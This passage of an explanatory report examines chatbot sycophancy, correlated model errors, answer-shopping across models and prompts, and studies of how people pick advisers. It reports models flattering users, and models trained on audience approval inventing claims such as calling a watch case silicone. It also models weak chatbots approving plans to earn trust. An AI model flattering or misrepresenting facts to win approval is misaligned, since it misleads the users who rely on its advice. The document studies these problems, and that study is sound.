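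This version assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to exactly the right action. Another theorem relaxes that assumption for users who report their beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, choose what looks best. It also assumes, roughly, that the user's information and the model's overlap, rather than being useful only when combined. The guarantee is very loose. With two possible actions, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to be 95% sure that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

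In the remaining theorem, the user tests all the models, picks the best one and uses only that. The loss is again at most 2*ε*, without any assumption about how information overlaps. An employer that tries out several models before signing a contract with one company fits this description fairly well.

To test the convex hull assumption, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense. They treated these ratings as the user's values and created 100 imperfect imitations by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mixture of the imitations had about 52% less error than the best single one. For films, they used real people's average ratings as the user's values, and the error fell by 71% to 75%, depending on how they restricted the weights. A plain average of the film raters did worse than the best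 single rater.

They also compared Americans' answers to opinion polls with the answers of nine language models. In the four surveys they present, with 50 randomly chosen people from each, a weighted mixture of the models' answers generally came closer to a person's opinions than the best single model. They then simulated small markets with up to six providers. The simulated user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second provider usually brought a clear gain.

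These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the assumption. The theorems require the mixture to be close to the user's interests for every action in every state, while the tests measure average error. In the moral scenarios, the same model also served as both the user and its imitators, so any bias they shared wouldn't have counted as an error.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover the shopper

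The theorems concern a user who wants to take the best action. The value *u*(*a*, *y*) depends on what the founder does and how the shop would fare, but not on how pleasant the advice was. One could extend the theory to include a founder's wish to hear a yes, but then the model that served the founder perfectly would be one that agreed, and competition would help to supply such a model.

The biases also have to offset one another. In the drug example, suppose the best treatment is sometimes no drug. The average of the three companies' interests still adds 0.1 to every drug but nothing to prescribing none. All three models now lean towards prescribing, and no choice of weights removes this lean. The smallest possible *ε* is 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. Adding more drug companies would shrink the bonus in the average, since each values only its own drug. But it wouldn't help if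 every company gained from any prescription at all.

Sycophancy is a shared bias of this kind, because each chatbot leans towards whoever is using it. Tests of current models have found this in all of them, though to different degrees. If every model is too encouraging about business plans, no weighted average of their answers will be discouraging.

The providers' motives also differ. Collina and colleagues assume that companies want to influence what the user does, and say explicitly that being chosen is not the goal. A drug company gains when a doctor prescribes its drug, even if a rival's model recommended it. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions mostly gains when people use its chatbot, and has little stake in whether the founder signs the lease.

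The providers must also react to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge deciding the case of a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction, the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, and their interests add up exactly to the judge's. Suppose each ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who hears nothing will convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which makes innocence just likely enough for the judge to acquit. The judge then decides two-thirds of cases correctly, the same share as if the judge convicted everyone. So consulting advisers with opposite biases doesn't by itself produce good advice.

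### News for readers who like to agree

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike inaccurate reporting but also dislike reports that contradict their beliefs. Suppose the evidence on a topic deserves a score of 3 out of ten and a reader believes it deserves a 9. The reader's dissatisfaction with a report of *x* is

*a*(*x* − 3)² + *b*(*x* − 9)²

where *a* is how much the reader cares about accuracy and *b* how much the reader cares about confirmation. The report that minimises this is (3*a* + 9*b*)/(*a* + *b*). A reader who cares equally about both is happiest with a 6, twice what the evidence supports.

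If all readers hold the same belief, a second newspaper doesn't make the news more accurate. Both papers print the version that pleases their readers most, and they compete by cutting the price. If readers disagree, the papers divide the market and slant in opposite directions. Someone who reads both can then work out roughly what happened. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy depends more on having readers with different beliefs than on having many newspapers.

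Nearly all founders with business plans hope for a yes, so they resemble the readers who all agree. Competition for them would tend to push every chatbot in the same direction. Users are divided on political questions, but a chatbot can slant left for one person and right for another because it writes each user a separate reply, whereas a newspaper prints one story for everyone. A user who consults several such chatbots may find that they all lean towards the user's own view, and so loses the protection that a reader gets from buying two newspapers. Economists have modelled a related pressure in credit ratings, where the companies that issue debt can choose who rates it.

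### When agreement looks like expertise

Flattery can benefit an adviser even if users don't enjoy it, although experiments have measured some demand for it. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, consider readers who want only the truth but don't know how well informed each source is. These readers judge a source partly by how plausible its reports seem, and reports that fit their existing beliefs seem more plausible.

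Suppose the founder is 80% confident that the plan is sound and has just found a new chatbot. The founder thinks it equally likely that this chatbot is always right and that it answers as if by tossing a coin. A chatbot that is always right would approve the plan with probability 0.8, by the founder's own reckoning, and a coin-tosser would approve it with probability 0.5. If the chatbot approves, the chance that it is the expert one becomes

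(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

If it disapproves, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

The founder started with 50% trust in the chatbot, so agreement raises that trust and disagreement lowers it a good deal. This is rational, because someone who is fairly sure of a claim should be suspicious of a stranger who denies it. But a founder who reasons this way and keeps using whichever chatbot they trust most will drift towards the agreeable ones, even without wanting flattery.

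By the same reasoning, a no should lower the founder's opinion of the plan as well as of the chatbot. Their confidence in the plan should fall from 80% to 57% after a no and rise to 92% after a yes.

If a weak chatbot acted to protect its reputation, it would approve more often than a coin toss would, since approval earns trust. But users who expect weak chatbots to flatter them will begin to treat disagreement as a sign of quality, which limits how often it approves. In this example, the balance comes when a weak chatbot approves 80% of the time, matching the founder's own confidence. Its answers then look exactly like an expert's, so the founder's trust in it stays at 50% whatever it says.

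A chatbot has more reason to answer honestly when the founder may later learn whether it was right. Suppose the chatbot knows that the plan is unsound, and the founder still assumes that an unreliable chatbot would answer by tossing a coin. If the shop opens and fails, the founder's trust in a chatbot that said no rises to 67%, while trust in one that said yes falls to zero. On average, saying no is better for the chatbot's reputation if the founder has more than about a one in three chance of learning the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly find less bias where readers have other ways to learn what happened. They also find that competition can reduce bias, because one outlet's reports can expose another's mistakes.

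That is a reason to ask several chatbots, provided the founder pays attention to their disagreements. But feedback on advice is often slow and can be one-sided. A founder who heeds the warning and doesn't open the shop never finds out whether it would have failed. Answers about arithmetic or computer code can be tested much sooner, so this theory predicts less flattery there.

### Models trained to win an audience

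In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for approval and measured how this affected their honesty. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024.

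OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 fictional people. Each read two versions of a message, wrote down some thoughts and picked a version. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

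| Model and task, with text feedback | Wins against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
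| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is large and appeared in all three rounds of checking. The sales result for Llama is much weaker, at about three more misleading pitches in a thousand, and two of the three checks found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

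The table also shows no consistent trade-off between honesty and success. Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat less honest but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more readers. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task did not.

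Simulated customers may also differ from real ones. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by showing pairs of them to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That closely matches the simulation, so this gain, at least, was not limited to the simulated audience. But neither audience bought the products, so neither could discover, for example, that the case wasn't silicone and ask for a refund. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, the chance of learning the truth was close to zero, which is when pleasing people is most rewarding. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

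The experiment is closer to advertising than to advice, since the models were promoting something rather than answering a user's question. It does show that selecting for approval can increase falsehood even when nobody asks for it, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks made GPT-4o more flattering. It doesn't show whether users would stay with the more flattering model afterwards.

### A game between two firms

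In an example with invented numbers, two chatbot companies have 50 users each, and each user is worth one point. Each company decides whether to make its model candid or agreeable. An agreeable model loses its maker 10 points through complaints, lawsuits and lost trust. If one model is candid and the other agreeable, 20 users switch to the agreeable one.

| What the companies choose | Payoffs if users leave the candid company | Payoffs if users leave the agreeable company |
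|---|---|---|
| Both candid | 50 each | 50 each |
| One candid, one agreeable | Candid 30, agreeable 60 | Candid 70, agreeable 20 |
| Both agreeable | 40 each | 40 each |

If users leave the candid company, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the drug companies. By being agreeable, a company gets 60 instead of 50 if its rival is candid, and 40 instead of 30 if its rival is agreeable. Both therefore choose to be agreeable and get 40, although each would have got 50 if both had stayed candid. Neither can fix this alone, so they would benefit from a standard that bound them both.

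If users leave the agreeable company, each company gains by being candid whatever its rival does, so the companies need no agreement to be candid. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, model such users, who choose at random among the firms that are right about them. With two firms, each firm's market share is half the sum of the proportion of users it is right about and the proportion that only it is right about. Suppose both firms are right about the same 80% of users, so each has a 40% share. If one firm switches to a model that is right about only 75% of users, but these include everyone the other firm gets wrong, its share rises to 47.5%. Its model is less accurate than before, but every user can now find a firm that is right about them.

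In that theory, competition helps because users can recognise an accurate answer. The founder can't tell which answer is accurate until the shop has been open for a while, and by then may have forgotten which chatbot gave which advice.

In the illustrative game, a company gains from being agreeable only if this attracts more than 10 extra users, because being agreeable costs as much as 10 users bring in. If it cost nothing, two agreeable companies would each earn 50, the same as two candid ones. Users would still get worse advice, but the companies would have no self-interested reason to want a common standard.

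The game also includes only users who switch permanently. A founder who asks a rival's chatbot one question and then returns has shopped for an answer, but the first company has not lost a customer. Whether companies need to coordinate to keep their models candid therefore depends on whether users move towards or away from the more candid model, and on how many of them don't come back.

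## How far models differ when asked the same question

A user gains from switching chatbots only if the next one gives a different answer. Researchers have compared the answers of dozens of models at a time to the same questions. The models disagree less often than independent advisers would, but often enough for a user who keeps switching to find many wrong answers.

### Which side the models take

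Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how far models side with the person asking. They took 30 decisions that economists study, such as how to split money between a stock fund and savings. For each decision, they wrote two opening messages from users leaning in opposite directions. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted the points for and against the user's leaning in most of the first replies, and a newer version did the same for the latest models. If the user leaned towards the stock fund, its higher expected return counted as a supporting point and the risk of a bad year as an opposing one.

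On average, all 102 models gave more supporting points than opposing ones, agreed with users and flattered them, but to different degrees. In the two OpenAI models that Conlon and Schwardmann used in their experiment on people, about 64% of the points in first replies supported the user. About 75 of the 102 models favoured the user less than that, and about 27 favoured the user more. None favoured the user as much as the two OpenAI models did when instructed to be more sycophantic.

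A founder who moved between these chatbots would therefore get different mixes of encouragement and objections, but none that leaned against the founder overall. In Collina and colleagues' theory, averaging can't remove this kind of shared bias.

The percentages are not agreement rates. A reply with three points for the stock fund and two against is lopsided, but it gives the user both objections and could reach either verdict.

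The scoring also makes the bias look smaller than it is. The rater found no points on either side in 26.9% of replies, which Conlon and Schwardmann scored as 50%. If a model scored 60% overall and had a typical share of such replies, its other replies would average about 64%. Counting points also takes some judgment. Research assistants who read a sample of conversations from the experiment agreed with Claude on 79% of the points and with one another on 73%. But random miscounting wouldn't push the scores of 102 models in the same direction.

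Since 2024 the supporting share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. We would expect the share to rise if companies were winning customers from one another through flattery, and by this measure it hasn't. More reasoning doesn't seem to lower the share. When Conlon and Schwardmann ran three of the models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, it moved by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

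Much of the favourable slant comes from how the user opens the conversation. In the first replies of the two OpenAI models, a given point appeared about 31% of the time when it supported the user's leaning and about 20% of the time when it opposed that leaning. So the founder could get a useful check from the first chatbot by opening a new conversation and writing as someone inclined to turn the lease down.

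### How often models make the same mistake

Someone shopping across models can get an undeserved yes if one of them makes the necessary mistake, and someone checking that answer can catch the mistake by asking a model that doesn't repeat it. In 2023 Toups and colleagues proposed studying both possibilities through ecosystem-level analysis. They followed each case through all the systems on a market and counted how many got it wrong, whereas evaluations usually measure how often one system is wrong.

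Suppose three systems each fail 20% of people. Everybody can find a system that works for them if the failures fall on different people, but a fifth of the public can't if they fall on the same people. Toups and colleagues found that the commercial services they studied failed on the same cases more often than chance would explain. Some of those cases were also hard for people. On images of skin conditions, for instance, dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted the mistakes that systems shared. Other researchers have suggested that systems fail together because they share training data, components or methods.

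Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two answers matched in 60% of such cases, against 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched in 42% of such cases, against 13% at random.

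Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When two accurate models are both wrong, comparing their answers is therefore less likely to reveal the error.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which comes close to measuring the ecosystem agreement rate (*A*). Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). With real models, about 20% got none, so *A* was about 80% instead of 99.7%. Shared error doesn't explain the whole gap, because some firms will have picked the same model and many of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

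Comparing models two at a time can understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas Chen would have expected about 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models. Because so few problems are involved, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

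How often models all fail on the same question depends partly on the question's format. In an earlier test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on only 160 of some 12,000 multiple-choice questions, or about 1.3%, and on one of these they all chose the same one of nine wrong answers. With ten options on offer, at least one of 37 models will often pick the right one by luck. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. People rarely give a chatbot a list of possible answers, so shared failure may be more common in ordinary use than multiple-choice tests suggest.

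### What the overlap means for shoppers and for checkers

The figures in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) can be used to work out what a shopper would have found. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had also judged each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. Each model was wrong between 28% and 36% of the time.

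All nine models were right on 29% of the items, so a shopper could have found at least one wrong answer on the other 71%. If nine models with these error rates had made their mistakes independently, that share would have been 97%. The earlier formula for models that sometimes share an answer gives 71% when *r* is about 0.4, close to the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured. The formula is less accurate for items that all nine got wrong. It predicts 13%, but the actual share was 5%.

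These figures probably overstate what a shopper could get on ordinary questions. Each item had two wrong answers, and a shopper usually wants a particular one. People also disagreed about many of the items.

Someone who wanted an honest check would have learned little from asking all nine models. Kohli calculates that their answers carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that five models would have given 90% of the benefit. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models that agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

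Consulting models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but it may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. Besides asking the models, they trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

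Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Two models can accept the same false claim even when their errors are unrelated. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% when their errors are unrelated and 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26. If each accepts only 10%, both will accept 3.3% at that same correlation. A user who wants a check therefore gains more from an accurate second model than from one with different origins. In the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

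Taking the models' written answers at face value, Gorbett and colleagues found that many said yes too readily. In just over half of the pairs, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%. Some models accepted both a claim and its opposite, as if 61 were both smaller and larger than 72. A founder could get a yes from such a model to both "Is the rent reasonable?" and "Is the rent too high?" The set included some very small models, so the leading chatbots are probably less prone to this.

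### Replies that look alike

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models on 100 such requests drawn from real conversations. They collected 50 replies to each request from each model and scored the similarity of each pair of replies with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Replies from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models produced identical phrases. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most replies compared it to a river.

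Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, but much of the similarity came from answering the same request.

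This criticism is especially important for shopping across models, because two reviews of the founder's plan could discuss the same rent and customers in much the same words and reach opposite conclusions. Similarity scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a second chatbot would give a different verdict.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found a long tail of uncommon replies. In their own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. They could increase the variety just by changing the prompt. If verdicts on business plans also include one common answer and a few rare ones, a persistent user could find the rare ones without any change to the models.

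### Asking again, rewording and switching

A second chatbot may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the choice of chatbot, since the first might also have answered differently if asked again. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, separated differences between chatbots from variation in each chatbot's own answers, using consumer chatbots as an ordinary person would. Twice a day for 30 days, five set-ups from three companies scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5, according to whether the actions would harm or benefit the country in the long run.

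Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day gave scores of opposite sign in under 1% of cases for Anthropic's Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral's chatbot and almost 4% for Google's Gemini. Two different set-ups did so in 4.3% of cases. Their scores also differed more in size, by 0.67 to 0.88 points on average, compared with 0.27 to 0.55 between two runs of one chatbot. (Two settings of the same Claude model were the exception and differed by only 0.38.)

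A user who disliked one of these verdicts would usually have had trouble getting the opposite one. But it would have been easy for a few actions, which the average doesn't show. For example, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions got a positive score in 54% of replies, a negative score in 29% and a zero in the rest. Vasilyev's figures may understate what a determined shopper could find, because three of the five set-ups were Anthropic's and none of the prompts revealed what the user hoped to hear.

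The chatbots also changed during the month without notice to users. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 gave a neutral score to 8% of the actions at one setting and 14% at another, compared with 0.3% and 2.5% on the other days before its successor came out. Mistral replaced the system behind its chatbot, and the chatbot's stated confidence in its scores dropped by about one point out of five. A founder who returns to the same chatbot a week later may get a different answer because the chatbot has changed.

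Vasilyev used one wording throughout. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared rewording a question with asking it again in the same words. Four models answered up to 150 questions from each of three sets, in seven wordings with the same meaning and five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to a question were more likely to be one right and one wrong if the wordings differed than if they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on questions about common misconceptions, this happened in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

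Faghih and colleagues then used the same formula as *A* to calculate each question's chance of getting at least one right answer in five tries, and averaged the results. Trying five wordings once each raised that chance by 1 to 10 points compared with repeating one wording five times. It also raised the chance of at least one wrong answer, by up to 11 points. A user who rewords a question is therefore more likely to get the answer they want, right or wrong, than one who presses "regenerate". These rewordings were neutral, and those of a user hoping for a particular answer would probably have a stronger effect.

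Models also differ in how consistent their answers are. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a test in which models were given descriptions of people and predicted their survey answers ten times. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no better than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 on one question and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) includes a small test of 20 factual questions, asked with a neutral framing, a promised reward or a threat. The leading models gave very consistent answers, while models with extra training on a narrow task did not. Resampling a consistent model rarely produces a different answer, so a shopper has to reword the question or try another model.

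The ranking of the three methods varies by task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 41% of the variation in the quality of creative work to the choice of model, 36% to the prompt and 11% to resampling. For the quantity of output, the shares are 51%, 4% and 34%.

On political questions, the answer can depend heavily on the model. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. They turned off random sampling as far as possible, and repeated answers were highly consistent, so the differences were mostly between models. The models' overall positions varied widely, and a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans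 on another.

Anyone who wanted support for their politics might therefore need a different model for each topic. Vasilyev found more agreement, but with fewer companies and a different task. Models that had to weigh a policy's effects may agree more than models that had to cast a vote.

### Searching for a result that will persuade others

A person who shops to persuade somebody else can search far more systematically than the founder did. In Baumann and colleagues' study of text labelling, a search through models and prompts could produce nearly any false difference and could remove an unwelcome result just as easily. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. A reversal would, for example, place Labour manifestos further to the right on economics than Conservative ones.

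A reader would have little chance of noticing that an analyst had shopped across models, because the published analysis would name one model and one sensible prompt, as an honest analysis would.

Researchers who aren't looking for a particular result can also reach wrong conclusions. A single reasonable set-up produced one about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology, and approached 70% for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance.

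Careful wording did little to prevent these errors. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in them, while the task explained 21% and the model's accuracy 8%. No style of prompt was reliably better than the others, but rewording still changed answers, so each new prompt gave a researcher another chance at the desired result.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways to reduce accidental errors. Human labels worked best against false findings. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, false findings occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Even with 1,000 human labels, conclusions of all kinds were wrong about 20% of the time. Statistical corrections for the models' mistakes brought false findings down to the intended rate, but increased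 the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

A reader could also require several set-ups to agree. Suppose a single set-up reports a false difference 27% of the time and misses a real one 31% of the time, roughly as the better models did. If three set-ups share an answer 40% of the time, which is about the correlation in Kohli's panel, all three will report a false difference about 12% of the time, but they will fail to agree on a real difference 53% of the time. The rule only works if someone fixes the three set-ups in advance, because otherwise a researcher could try dozens and report three that gave a favourable answer.

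### What a word means in court

Courts have begun to face this problem in disputes over the ordinary meaning of words. Judge Newsom's question about landscaping came from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), where a contractor wanted his insurer to cover a claim over a trampoline. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the question was whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them. Newsom discussed chatbots in concurrences, separate opinions that support the court's result but don't bind later courts.

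In *Snell*, Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use a word because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines. In *Deleon*, he made the more modest claim that chatbots could be used alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, using nine versions of the question. One version ended with "yes or no?" and another with "no or yes?" Others asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was covered, or listed two options in either order. These changes should not affect the meaning of a term such as "landscaping".

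The answers still changed with the phrasing and differed across model families and sizes. Purushothama and colleagues also compared them with the judgments of 1,338 Americans on the same disputes and found a moderate correlation at best. In earlier work that they describe, Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions and found that several models were sensitive to the wording. Most of the models in these studies are well behind today's, and the newer chatbots in Vasilyev's test gave fairly consistent answers. But that test used only one wording, so it doesn't show that newer models are no longer sensitive to phrasing.

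With 15 models and nine phrasings, a lawyer can try 135 combinations and show the court only one. Purushothama and colleagues warn that parties with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. In litigation, the opposing lawyer can run the same search and present the contrary answer, a safeguard the founder's bank lacks. The two lawyers want opposite things, like the two landlords in Milgrom and Roberts's theory. A judge who consults a chatbot alone has no opponent to do this, but others can repeat the queries if the opinion discloses them.

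*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if all models agreed. Asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that the word has one correct meaning. In the trampoline case, ordinary speakers may disagree, but ChatGPT gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, and other prompts led to an equally tidy no. A more candid answer to the judge would have been that people are likely to be divided, and it would also have given a lawyer less reason to keep asking.

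### What ordinary users would notice

Audits measure which answers are available, not how many people look for them. Conlon and Schwardmann could compare the replies of 102 models, but the founder sees one reply at a time and may not notice that one chatbot raised three objections and another raised two. Baumann and colleagues ran their combinations automatically, whereas a person would have to think of each prompt and might give up after the third.

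Audits may also miss favourable answers that real users find. The comparison of 102 models covers only the first reply to a standard message. A founder can argue with that reply, ask again without mentioning the rent, or send ten more messages describing the loyal customers.

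## Experiments on which adviser people choose

People often pick an adviser by name or reputation, before they know what the advice will be. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 Americans a choice of this kind between two chatbots that check news headlines. Both ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, while the other had right-leaning outlets and principles. The menu only listed some of the outlets each would search, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and didn't describe either chatbot as political.

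Most of the liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most of the conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of the moderates chose the left-leaning bot, perhaps because they thought its outlets were more reliable.

A bot that shared a participant's politics was a poor source of favourable answers. Each participant checked eight political headlines, half of them false, and had to use the same bot for all eight. Both bots had to cite fact-checking sites where they could. The left-leaning bot labelled about 90% of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one between 80% and 91%, depending on the kind of headline. So if a liberal hoped that a false story about a Republican was true, the left-leaning bot would usually label it false. Participants mostly accepted such verdicts. On a five-point scale, their trust in false headlines fell by an average of 0.85 points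 after a correct verdict, and their trust in true ones rose by 1.09.

Another 412 people used both bots, one after the other, and the uncongenial bot changed their minds too. Political distance from the bot made no detectable difference to how much trust in false headlines fell. It mattered only for true headlines that were unwelcome to the participant, where a politically distant bot raised trust less than a moderate one did. People can evidently prefer a congenial adviser and still accept a correction from an uncongenial one.

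Participants also believed the bots' mistakes. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Someone who could have tried both bots on every headline would have had more such mistakes to choose from. The two error rates imply that at least one bot would have failed to call a false headline false in somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of cases, depending on how far their errors overlapped. But participants chose a bot before seeing any answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have looked for those mistakes.

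Choosing a like-minded adviser can be sensible. The experiment *Audi Alteram Partem*, named after the Latin maxim that a judge should hear the other side too, examines when the maxim is good advice. Participants choose between two sources with opposite biases. Each source reports the truth when it is informed and the answer it is biased towards when it is not.

Suppose the founder is 70% sure that the plan is sound and can consult either an optimist or a pessimist. Each adviser knows the answer half the time. When they don't know, the optimist says yes and the pessimist says no. The optimist says no only when they know the plan is unsound, so the founder should follow that advice. By following the optimist, the founder decides correctly about every sound plan and half of the unsound ones, or 85% of plans (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). After a no from the pessimist, the chance that the plan is unsound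 is only 46%, so the founder would still go ahead, and would be right only 70% of the time. The pessimist would have to know the answer about 79% of the time to be as useful as the optimist.

This defence works only if the optimist rejects plans they know are bad and the founder accepts that rejection instead of looking for another optimist.

### Asking other people for advice

In *Motivated Advice Seeking*, Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer ran five studies of how people seek advice from one another on decisions such as quitting a job or renovating a kitchen. People sought out advisers they expected to agree with them and slanted their questions towards the option they preferred, according to The Irish Times' *The truth about financial advice*. The investment website TEBI gives some of the figures in *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025). In one experiment, expecting an adviser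 to back their favourite option made participants 43% more likely to turn to that person. When people described real dilemmas of their own, they gave on average 0.32 more reasons for the option they preferred than for the alternatives.

Advisers correctly identified the option the advice seeker preferred 63% of the time and recommended it 70% of the time. This may not have been flattery, since people often prefer the better option and these advisers had heard more reasons for it. Agreement made advice seekers more confident and more satisfied, whether or not it improved their decisions.

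Advice seekers can also reveal what they think without meaning to. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who wanted advice about a quantity included their own thinking in 20% to 50% of requests, as a founder does by asking "Is £3,000 a month about right for the rent?" This makes it harder for the adviser to form an independent judgment.

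Older research on news and politics is more mixed. In *Psychology of advisor choice*, Jaquiery reviews it and finds moderate evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them, but poor evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree. The evidence is weaker when the tasks are more realistic. Shopping for an answer involves both habits, as when the founder looked for a yes and ignored three noes.

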